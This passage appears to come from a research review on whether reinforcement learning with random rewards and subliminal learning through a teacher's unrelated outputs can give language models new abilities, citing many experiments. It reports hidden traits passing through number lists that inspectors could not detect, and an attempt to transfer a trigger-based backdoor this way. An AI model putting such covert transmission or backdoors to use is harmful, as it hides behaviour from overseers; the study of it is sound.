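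Under the same rule, training on the shared responses raised the mid-training model's score to 38–39%, slightly below where the pretraining model had started, and lowered the pretraining model's score to 21–29%. The share of the mid-training model's responses with a formatted final answer also fell, from 93.5% to about half. Mid-training may have taught the model an answer format that made its arithmetic worse, and random updates may sometimes have weakened that habit. Mao and colleagues have not validated the alternative rule, but the results under it show that recovery and test artefacts are hard to separate in this experiment.

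### Prompts made of random tokens

Random rewards can have a large effect even when the training problems make no sense. Mao and colleagues took the checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and replaced each training problem with random tokens. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the labels for the question and answer. In the other, they randomized the whole prompt. They tested both versions on real problems.

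With the instruction, the 32 runs ended between 0% and 68.5%. Four gained more than 10 points and eight fell to 5% or below, so the average dropped to 17.5%. Without it, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%, even though the weights of the trained adapters had changed by a similar amount. Qwen2.5-7B's scores likewise ranged from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction, but only from 43% to 51% without it.

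These gains can't come from facts or methods in the training problems, because there were none. The instruction may bring out mathematical habits that random updates then strengthen or weaken. A simpler explanation is that the test used the same instruction, so training with it was more likely to change the model's test answers. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the instruction's effect, because the researchers also excluded digits and some mathematical words from the fully random prompts.

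Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that the choice of real prompts matters too. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 prompts from general conversations, the model improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. But training on 100 mathematics prompts lowered an OLMo 3 model's score on a test of school mathematics from 86% to about 32%, while leaving its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions largely intact. Narrow training seems to concentrate the effect on one subject without determining whether the model gets better or worse at it.

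### Learning a procedure without storing the facts

A model can improve at arithmetic without drawing on stored facts, because each problem determines its answer. Mao and colleagues show this clearly with a task about invented people and cities. Each prompt lists eight facts, such as who teaches whom and who lives where, and then asks where a person or that person's teacher lives. There are four cities, so guessing scores 25%. No model could have stored the answers during pretraining, because the researchers made up the facts.

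A fairly early pretraining checkpoint scored 3.0% on this task before training with correct rewards and 97% after. It had learned how to find and combine facts in a prompt, not where any particular person lived.

Random rewards again produced some impressive runs, with best scores of 35–81% at the four mid-training checkpoints tested, but the average score fell by 7–37 points at all four. These models started at 46.5–66%, so their scores had much further to fall than those in the arithmetic experiment. For this task, the claim that later checkpoints benefit more from random rewards holds only for the best runs.

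If the scoring rule is sound, a reproducible gain from random rewards therefore shows that a usable procedure was already available to the model. It does not show that the model had stored particular facts. Testing for stored facts requires questions whose answers can't be worked out from the prompt, such as when the World Health Organization was founded.

### Why the model must sometimes succeed

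Correct rewards can strengthen a response only after the model has produced it. Clay and colleagues tested this by training models to write a particular film quotation, rewarding them only when the whole quotation appeared.

| Model | Wrote the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

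If p is the chance that one response succeeds, the chance of at least one success in a group of G responses is

1 − (1 − p)^G.

With groups of eight, about 25% of groups would contain at least one success for Qwen2-7B, but only 4% would for Qwen3-1.7B. Most groups would therefore cause no update. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model was large enough to learn the quotation. After Clay and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to raise its starting rate to 42.8%, reinforcement learning brought the rate to 100%.

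Rewarding partial progress can help. On one competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially gave the right answer in 3.92% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while also rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The solution was already accessible to the model, since at 3.92% it would almost certainly have solved the problem at least once in 128 attempts. The results therefore support a narrower claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that detailed rewards can teach behaviour almost absent from the original model. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation, still scored 0% when it earned partial credit for similar text.

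Step-by-step rewards also carry much more information than a reward for the final answer alone. A judge with access to the correct steps can guide a model through a solution it could not have found on its own, so gains from such rewards may include some transfer of new knowledge.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends ability or sharpens it

Researchers disagree about whether training with correct rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it already has. Much of the debate concerns pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Yue and colleagues. Across six reinforcement learning methods, trained models did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

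Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 60%. Training has sharpened the model, making some solutions reliable and losing others. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that such results reflect how training redistributes probability between problems, and do not show that the base model sets an absolute limit on what the trained model can solve.

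*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) looked for new abilities by comparing 20 published models with the reasoning models they were trained from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. Subtracting the problems that only the original model solved from those that only the trained model solved left a gain of at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics tests. The study counted a problem as unsolved after eight failed attempts, which is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve it. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up as evidence of new ability after further attempts or a reading of the solutions.

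Changing a small share of a model's tokens can produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" was enough on its own to raise its score to 13.2%. The base model could evidently write most of a correct solution, but it often failed to make the choices that led to one.

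There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved the test problems that combined them, even in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then didn't help two Qwen models, but it raised a Gemma model's score from 0% to 47.6% on the first attempt and to 50.0% within 64 attempts. Before this training, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once, which was enough for it to start learning.

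This result meets the test for a real extension of ability proposed in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which is that the model can solve problems it previously could not, given the same large number of attempts. But Gemma already had both operations and occasionally combined them, so the reward did not need to supply them. The result counts as a new ability if "ability" means reliably combining the operations, but not if it means the operations themselves. Mao and colleagues leave the effect of random rewards on pass@k to future work, so their experiments do not show how often the successful procedures were already available.

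*Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. Distillation raised the student's pass@k at every k, and most at high k, while reinforcement learning mainly made the first attempt more reliable. A teacher's probabilities can favour a better next token even in a response that fails, but a reward for the final answer gives the student nothing to learn from until one of its responses succeeds.

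## How a teacher's unrelated outputs can carry information

A teacher's outputs might carry an answer into a model, which random rewards cannot do. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature*) reports the original owl experiment, a mathematical reason to expect subliminal learning, and one case in which the student gained an ability it had never had.

### The owl experiment and its controls

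The teacher in the main experiment was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, given an instruction saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. Cloud and colleagues asked it to continue short lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. This copy, the student, never saw the owl instruction, but after training it named owls as its favourite animal much more often. As a control, the researchers prepared 10,000 lists from GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction.

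*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A student trained on number lists from an ordinary teacher named them in 2.9%, so training on number lists does not by itself make a model favor cats. A student trained on lists from a teacher that favored cats named them in 91.1%.

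Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait by reading the lists, and the language models they asked could not reliably detect it. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected students built from the same model but not students built from Qwen2.5. The effect also failed to pass between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, although all three split text into tokens the same way. If the lists had referred to owls in some generally meaningful way, a different model should have been able to learn from them.

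The signal seems to take different forms in different models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the replies, the effect on GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Much of the signal must therefore have been in how the numbers were arranged. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced all the numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These artificial lists kept 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. The Pythia result resembles the earlier secret-bit example, in which a slight excess of odd numbers revealed the bit.

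A cat-loving teacher might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether such learned associations explain the effect. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If learned associations carried the signal, the noise should have blurred them and weakened the effect, but the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. Accidental connections in the weights probably carry much of the signal, though learned associations may still contribute.

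Qwen already contained information about cats and named them 3.1% of the time, so training only had to make an existing answer more common. These results therefore do not show that number lists can supply missing knowledge.

### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. The theorem is easiest to follow when the student minimises squared error. Both models start with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher by a small step d, to θ₀ + d. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on some input x, which can be anything.

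1. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output on x for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by about J d.
2. The student's loss is half the sum of the squared differences. Its gradient with respect to the student's weights is about −JᵀJ d, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
3. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a step size of η the student moves by

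   s = η · JᵀJ d.

4. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

   d · s = η · dᵀJᵀJ d = η · ‖J d‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's. The overlap is zero only if, to this level of approximation, the teacher's step left its outputs on x unchanged.

The result also applies to whatever the teacher was learning. Suppose that d was one step of gradient descent on a loss L, so that d = −ε∇L for some small ε. The student's step then changes L by about

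∇L · s = −(η/ε) · ‖J d‖²,

which is zero or negative. The student gets better at the teacher's original task, or at least no worse, without seeing any of the data for that task. L could measure how rarely the model chooses owls or how badly it predicts the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. The derivation never uses the content of L, so the theorem does not distinguish preferences from knowledge.

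The theorem applies only when each model takes one small step from the same starting point and the student sees the teacher's full outputs. Training on sampled tokens moves the student in the same direction on average, but with a lot of noise. Filtering also matters, because a student trained only on selected replies is no longer imitating exactly what the teacher does. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the owl result, though it makes that result less surprising.

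### An example with two weights

The theorem also doesn't establish how much the student gains. For example, suppose a model has two weights, both initially zero, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher's training moves its weights to (1, 1), so d = (1, 1). The student imitates the teacher on the input (1, 0), where the output depends only on the first weight. Here J = (1, 0), so J d = 1 and JᵀJ d = (1, 0). With enough training on this input, the student's weights reach (1, 0) and stay there. The student then matches the teacher perfectly on its training data, but its second weight is still zero.

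| Test input | Teacher's output | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a fact depends only on the second weight, as in the second row, this training can't teach it to the student, however long it runs. In the last row, the student agreed with the teacher before training and disagrees afterwards. The theorem guarantees that the student moves in the teacher's general direction, but that can still make the student less like the teacher on a particular question.

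Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured the same limit in larger networks. They trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then made a teacher by continuing the training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped, and trained a student to match only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. To estimate how much of the swap the digit outputs could reveal, they calculated

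χ = (g · d_visible) / (g · d).

In this formula, d is the change in weights caused by the swapped labels, d_visible is the part of that change that someone could reconstruct from the digit outputs, and g is the direction the weights must move to produce more swaps. In the two-weight example, a behaviour that depends equally on both weights has g = (1, 1), so χ = ½.

For two convolutional networks, a common design for images, χ was close to zero and the students picked up almost none of the swapping. For a narrow, fully connected network, χ was about 0.11, and the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did. Wider fully connected networks passed on less of the swapping. The student's training data was the same throughout, so the network's design alone can determine whether a hidden change passes from teacher to student.

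The student's performance also depends on how far the teacher has moved from the starting weights. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, students first did better as this distance grew, because the teacher's outputs carried a stronger signal. Beyond a certain distance students did worse, because J changes as the weights move and the approximation behind the theorem breaks down.

Results from the number-list experiments vary just as much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers, while students trained with low-rank adapters of rank 8, 32 and 256 did so in 20.8%, 50.4% and 22.0%. Without the model's standard opening instruction at test time, the rank-32 student's rate fell to 12.9%. They saw no effect with full fine-tuning and concluded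 that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of adapters. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, disputes this, reporting that the effect appears at every rank and with full fine-tuning when the training settings suit each case. The two groups also asked different questions and used different amounts of data. A failed attempt at subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that a teacher's data is harmless, since another training run on similar data might succeed.

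The prompts given to the teacher also affect how strongly its preference transfers. Li and colleagues found that a student trained on the cat-loving teacher's number lists named cats in 90.8% of answers, compared with 63.1% when trained on its replies to random gibberish and 34.3% when trained on its replies to medical questions. They suggest that less structured prompts exercise more of the network, much as an input of (1, 1) would exercise both weights in the small example. That fits the medical result, but it doesn't explain why numbers worked better than gibberish. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose instead, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that the student mostly learns a single shift in its activations.

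### A digit classifier trained on noise

To show that a student can gain something it lacked, an experiment needs a student that certainly did not have it. Cloud and colleagues used a small image classifier with random starting weights, which knows nothing about digits or anything else. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated their experiment 100 times with different random seeds. The network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs. Ten of the outputs stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three, the auxiliary outputs, stand for nothing. Each run went as follows:

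1. The teacher and the student received the same random starting weights.
2. The teacher trained on 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits, using only its ten digit outputs. Its auxiliary outputs changed as well, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
3. The student trained on 60,000 images of random noise. Its only task was to match the teacher's probabilities over the three auxiliary outputs.
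4. The researchers tested the student's digit outputs on 10,000 new pictures of digits.

The student trained without any digits, labels or the teacher's digit outputs, but it still classified 55.3% of the digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26.3% to 76.0% across runs, so the amount transferred was hard to predict even under ideal conditions.

The gain comes through the hidden layers, which the auxiliary and digit outputs share. Matching the teacher's auxiliary outputs pulls the student's hidden layers towards the teacher's. The student's digit outputs can use the changed layers because their weights still have the values that the teacher's started with. Li and colleagues tested each part of this explanation in a similar network.

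| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same starting weights, training only the hidden layer | 73.1% |
| Same starting weights, training only the auxiliary output weights | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

The student with different starting weights is the most useful control, because it was trained in the same way on the same kind of data and learned nothing about digits. The noise images and auxiliary outputs therefore help only a network that can use the information they carry about this particular teacher, and they contain no general information about how to recognise digits.

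Transfer can work even when the teacher and student start from different weights. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Through Noise* that, in the digit experiment, the two models need compatible output layers, but their other starting weights need not closely match. Tang and colleagues also passed animal preferences between language models with different starting weights. Identical starting weights are one way to meet the compatibility requirement, and the theorem shows only that they are enough.

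The theorem covers a single step, but Kitkana and Arora trained each student for about 300. They therefore checked at every step whether imitating the teacher's auxiliary outputs also improved the student at digits. It did on 78% of steps, though only slightly. The cosine similarity between the update directions for the two tasks averaged 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When they repeated the training without the small part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%. The student still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before, so the tiny but persistent overlap was evidently responsible for the whole gain.

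The ability can only have come from the teacher, so this is a transfer of new knowledge. Random weights hold no knowledge of digits, and noise contains none. The test was a ten-way choice on new pictures, so the result is unlikely to be a test artefact.

The conditions were unusually favourable, however. For each noise image, the student received two independent numbers (the third probability follows from the other two), 120,000 in total. The network has about 270,000 weights, so the data described the teacher in great detail. A list of sampled numbers contains far less information about the billions of weights in a language model. Recognising digits is also a general skill, so a student whose hidden layers are only roughly right will still classify many pictures correctly, whereas a date or a chemical quantity has to be recalled exactly.

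### Memorised answers in soft labels

Behrens and Zdeborová studied the harder case of arbitrary facts, where each answer is random and no general skill can help. One version of their experiment used points on a plane with 20 possible labels instead of three. In that version, soft labels raised a student's accuracy on unseen points from about 6% to 66%.

In their simplest model, a student can work out a teacher's answers for points it has never seen. The teacher has 1,600 weights and scores each point by multiplying the point's 1,600 coordinates by the matching weights and adding the results. A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. Suppose the teacher has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 2,400 points, and the student receives the teacher's exact scores for 1,920 of them. Each score gives the student an equation with the same 1,600 unknown weights. With more equations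 than unknowns, the student can solve for the weights and use them to work out the teacher's answers for the other 480 points.

Plain labels would show only whether each score was above or below zero, and many sets of weights could produce the same labels. A teacher of this kind can memorise about two random labels per weight, which is more than a student needs to see to recover them all. In the experiments, students that saw 80% of the points recovered at least 99% of the remaining labels once the teacher had memorised about 1.26 labels per weight, very close to the predicted 1.25. The student does not need the teacher's starting weights, because the scores alone determine the teacher's final weights.

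Behrens and Zdeborová also tried a language model, GPT-2, with an added classification layer. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and assigned each to one of 1,000 classes at random. The teacher memorised the assignments. Students then trained on its soft labels for some of the sequences and were tested on the rest.

| Share of sequences used to train the student | Accuracy on the other sequences |
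|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

In the first row, the student trained on 1,200 sequences and correctly classified about 1,000 of the 4,800 it had never seen. Guessing would score 0.1%, or about five correct. GPT-2 can't have learned these assignments in pretraining, because the researchers invented them, and a random class can't be inferred from the sequence. The student therefore can't have been recovering knowledge it already had. A test artefact is also implausible, because there were 1,000 equally likely classes.

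A teacher's soft labels for examples of one class carry information about other classes, in the small probabilities they assign to those classes. In a network with 100 classes, Behrens and Zdeborová removed every training example of one class. The student still did well on that class, as long as the soft labels of the other examples included it. When they instead deleted the class from those soft labels, accuracy on it collapsed, even though the student still trained on examples of it.

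A higher temperature τ makes these small probabilities easier to learn from. If a teacher's scores for three classes are 10, 4 and 2, the soft label at τ = 1 is 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.03%, which is nearly a plain label. At τ = 10 it is 50.0%, 27.5% and 22.5%, and the student has to reproduce the whole pattern to match it. At an extremely high temperature, all three approach 33.3% and the differences disappear. The GPT-2 students trained at τ = 20.

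An arithmetic experiment shows how much this setting matters. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a teacher on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped before it learned the general rule, so it had only memorised answers. At τ = 10, a student trained on enough of those sums correctly answered all the memorised sums left out of its own training. It did no better than the teacher on sums the teacher had never seen, so it had learned the memorised answers but not the rule. At τ = 0.1, the students' results no longer depended on what the teacher had learned, and with enough examples they could learn the rule themselves.

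Comparing the two kinds of sum is a useful control for any claim of transfer. A student that learned a general skill from its data should do well on both kinds, while one that received the teacher's memories should do better on the sums the teacher memorised.

As with the points on a plane, the GPT-2 students trained on the task they were tested on, so their data was much more closely related to the test than the number lists were. Each soft label also gives a probability for every class, including the correct classes of the unseen sequences. The digit classifier trained on unrelated data, but it gained a general skill. Neither experiment shows a language model picking up facts its teacher had memorised from text about something else, although Dubiński and colleagues report that some skills can pass between language models in this way.

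## Telling a strengthened skill from a new one

Dubiński and colleagues ran two experiments on the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In one, the student already had a weak form of the skill its teacher had mastered, and in the other it could not have had the skill.

### A skill the student partly had

The weak skill was letter counting. Each question listed 11 to 13 English words and asked how many times a given letter appeared in them. The 3,300 test questions were split equally among the 11 possible answers, 0 to 10, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 9.1%. The untrained model scored 27.3%.

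The researchers trained a teacher on 39,600 counting questions with correct answers, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%. The teacher then answered everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and the researchers removed any text with words related to counting or spelling. A student fine-tuned on 11,000 of these answers scored 44.1% on counting, although its training used only the teacher's sampled tokens, not its probabilities.

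As a control, the untrained model answered the same 11,000 prompts, and another student trained on those answers with the same settings and random seed. This control student scored 26.6%. The two sets of training data differed only in which model had written the answers, so practice at following instructions can't explain the gain. The kind of recovery that unrelated text causes in unlearned models can't explain it either, because that would have raised the control student's score too.

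The gain was larger when the teacher and student both had adapters only on their attention layers, which move information between tokens. That student scored 59.8%, even though its teacher was slightly worse at counting (95.2%).

It is harder to say whether the student acquired a better counting procedure or began to apply its own more reliably. Dubiński and colleagues tried to bring out the skill in the untrained model with six instructions, including a warning that the true count is usually larger than it first appears. The best instruction raised the model's score only to 29.8%, and adding worked examples lowered it. The student evidently needed more than a reminder to be careful, but it may already have had the skill before training, even though these prompts failed to bring it out.

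The teacher's answers did not help a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano. It scored 9.5% after training on them, compared with 9.3% for its own control, although training directly on counting questions raised its score to 80.9%. This fits the earlier finding that animal preferences did not pass between different models. But Nemotron's starting score of 9.8% was barely above what it would get by always giving the same answer, so it also had almost no skill to strengthen.

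### A function that no model could have known

For the second experiment, the researchers invented a function by drawing the weights of a small neural network at random. The network takes four whole numbers from −50 to 50, passes them through two layers of 16 units and returns four whole numbers. For the input −4, −16, −3, 25, for example, the answer is 5, 6, −3, 3. Including the constants added at each layer, the network has

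(4 · 16 + 16) + (16 · 16 + 16) + (16 · 4 + 4) = 420

parameters.

Qwen could not have known the function beforehand, because its 420 numbers were drawn at random and Qwen's starting weights did not depend on them. A test score could not guarantee this. Memorised answers can't explain a good result either, because the teacher trained on only 50,000 of about 104 million possible inputs, and the 3,000 test inputs were all new.

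Dubiński and colleagues measured success with

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the correct output, ŷ is the model's answer and ȳ is the average correct output. Perfect answers score 1. Always giving the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

The teacher reached 0.92. It then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 everyday instructions, and the researchers removed any text containing digits or words from the task's prompt. The student trained on soft labels covering the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, after the researchers had also deleted digits, number words and words such as "minus" from those labels. The student reached 0.38.

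For comparison, the best linear fit, which predicts each output as a weighted sum of the four inputs plus a constant, scored 0.27. The student must therefore have learned some of the function's curves as well as its general slope. However, this result came from the best of three random networks.

| Random network | Linear fit | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
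| 3 (the main result) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

On average, the students scored 0.28, about the same as the linear fits. That weakens the claim that students learn the complicated part of the function, though all three students beat the linear fit on one of the four outputs, which a linear formula predicts badly.

The two weaker results are still evidence of transfer. A student that knows nothing about a random network cannot predict whether an output will rise or fall as an input increases, so it cannot reliably score above zero. A score of 0.21 on 3,000 new inputs therefore means that the student learned something about this particular network. The linear fit only helps to show how much it learned.

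### Learning the format without the function

Another student trained on the same text with the same settings, but it saw only the tokens the teacher had sampled. This student, described earlier, always answered with four whole numbers, but its R² was 0.00, so it had learned the format without learning the function.

Other ways of scoring would have hidden this failure. The student had learned little more than roughly how large the numbers should be. Its answers were off by 5.88 on average, slightly worse than the error of 5.46 from always giving the average answer. But the untrained model's answers were off by 28.62 when Dubiński and colleagues told it which format to use, so by that comparison alone, the student would seem to have eliminated about four-fifths of the error. The untrained model could learn about as much from eight worked examples in its prompt, which gave an error of 6.05.

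Some of the format may not have come from the teacher's special training. The student had practised writing bare lists separated by commas, and a question containing four numbers in brackets is easy to answer with another list of four. A control student trained on the untrained model's word lists would show how much the teacher contributed. The researchers used that control for letter counting but do not report one here.

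A format is also much easier to pass on than a function. A single small change that makes the student more likely to write lists of numbers improves the format of every answer. To learn the function, the student has to change its answer correctly for each input.

### A rule that applies only sometimes

A conditional rule is more complicated than a format but simpler than a function. Dubiński and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Its students trained on soft labels for number lists, which contained neither names nor French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. They also did so on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on.

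The original model presumably knew French and which names are female, so the students only had to learn the connection between them. Because the researchers chose this connection arbitrarily, it must have come from the teacher.

An earlier attempt to pass on a conditional rule transferred the behaviour but not its condition. In *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning?*, Kunnavakkam and a co-author trained a Llama model to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". Students trained on its ordinary answers named owls more often, but starting a prompt with "mango" made no difference.

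The French experiment also shows how much harder it is to learn from sampled tokens than from soft labels. One student trained on 4.5 million number lists without soft labels, 50 times as many as the other students had. It gave no French answers until it had seen about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers then peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The sampled-token student in the random-network experiment had only 260,000 different examples, so it might have learned part of the function with many more. The French comparison isn't exact, though, because the researchers also created that student's teacher in a different way.

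### Whether one steering vector explains subliminal learning

Blank and colleagues argue that subliminal learning mostly consists of acquiring a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations whatever the input. If this were true of all subliminal learning, a student model could gain only what adding one such vector can produce.

Their main experiments used a teacher with an instruction to love cats. They measured two vectors:

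v(teacher) = average of [h(x, cat instruction) − h(x, neutral instruction)]

v(student) = average of [h′(x, neutral instruction) − h(x, neutral instruction)]

Here x is a prompt asking for numbers, h is the original model's activation, and h′ is the trained student's activation. The teacher's vector represents the effect of the instruction on the model, and the student's vector represents the effect of training on the number lists.

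During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made that model favour cats, and cancelling it in the trained student removed more than half the preference. When the researchers cancelled the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost no preference for cats.

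The account also predicts which preferences training on number lists will transmit. Blank and colleagues computed a vector for each of 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector to the original model nor training it on number lists made it name the animal. Students also learned vectors that the researchers had chosen at random, but acquired no recognisable trait. On this view, number lists can transmit almost any vector, but a vector changes behaviour only if the model already associates it with something.

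That would explain why preferences often pass from teacher to student in a crude form. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on number lists from teachers told to love cats, and others on lists from teachers told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the subject of cats, not the teacher's opinion of them. With the colour crimson, the opinion did pass. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

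Hadley and Gultepe found evidence against the account as a general rule. They compared teachers that had been given an instruction with teachers that had a steering vector added directly. Students of the steered teachers imitated the vector, most strongly at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of the instructed teachers showed no such pattern, even though they acquired the preference about as well or better. A steering vector trained on the instructed teachers' lists also failed to pass on the preference reliably. Blank and colleagues did find such a vector in Llama 3.1 8B, which Hadley and Gultepe also tested, so a difference between models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. However, Blank and colleagues trained their Llama students on paraphrased text instead of number lists, and the two groups calculated their vectors differently.

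Blank and colleagues acknowledge limits to their account. Adding the teacher's vector to the original model reproduced only about 32% of the instruction's effect on how well the model predicted the teacher's number lists. They describe the effect as "primarily mediated" by one vector, a weaker claim than the one in their conference abstract. They also repeated the experiment in which a student learns to recognise digits from noise, but trained only the constants added at each layer, the closest equivalent of a steering vector. Accuracy stayed near 10%, the score for guessing. The account therefore fails for the digit classifier, where the student certainly gained a new skill.

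### Prompts, vectors and shifted inputs

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a prompt or a steering vector could reproduce what their students had learned. No prompt did so for the random network. Describing the network's layers and the range of its outputs gave an average error of 12.30, and 128 worked examples lowered it to 5.59, slightly worse than always giving the average output.

A steering vector trained directly on correct answers, with the model's weights fixed, did much better. It scored 0.39, about the same as the student. The researchers then changed the test inputs, first by adding 0.5 to every number and then by writing the original numbers as words.

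| Test inputs | Linear fit | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Whole numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

With the shifted numbers, the student kept 76% of its original score, the same share as the teacher, while the vector kept only 28%. One would expect this if the student had acquired part of the teacher's way of computing the function, while the vector had provided a shortcut that works mainly for whole numbers written as digits.

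Letter counting gave a similar result. The best vector reached 48.8%, more than the weaker student's 44.1% but less than the stronger student's 59.8%. On questions with counts from 11 to 15, which were outside the teacher's training range, the stronger student scored 11.1%, the vector 0.0%, and the untrained model 0.1%.

These results are evidence against the idea that a single vector explains everything, but they don't rule out every version of it. The researchers added their vector at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Blank and colleagues often added theirs at every prompt token and sometimes at every layer. A vector applied more widely might generalise better. The student and the vector also had different training data, which could account for some of the difference.

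Adding a vector can give a model information it lacked, even though the model's weights don't change. This happened with the random network, where the vector succeeded on the original inputs. The vector contained 2,048 adjustable numbers, and training on correct answers put information about the function into them. The same could be true of letter counting, so the score of 48.8% does not prove that the untrained model already knew how to count that well. A vector is better evidence of latent knowledge if the researchers computed it without using the answers being tested.

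### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning and concluded that it happens only with low-rank adapters. That would make it matter less, since developers can also update all of a model's weights. With adapters, the effect was usually strongest at an intermediate rank, but that rank varied widely. Students named cats most often at rank 8 (39.0% of answers) and eagles most often at rank 128 (71.9%).

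The learned change was also narrow. The students' standard opening instruction contained the name "Qwen", and switching the adapter on only while the model processed that name restored most of the preference. At ranks below 64, a single dominant direction in the adapter's weights also restored most of it, which supports the steering-vector account.

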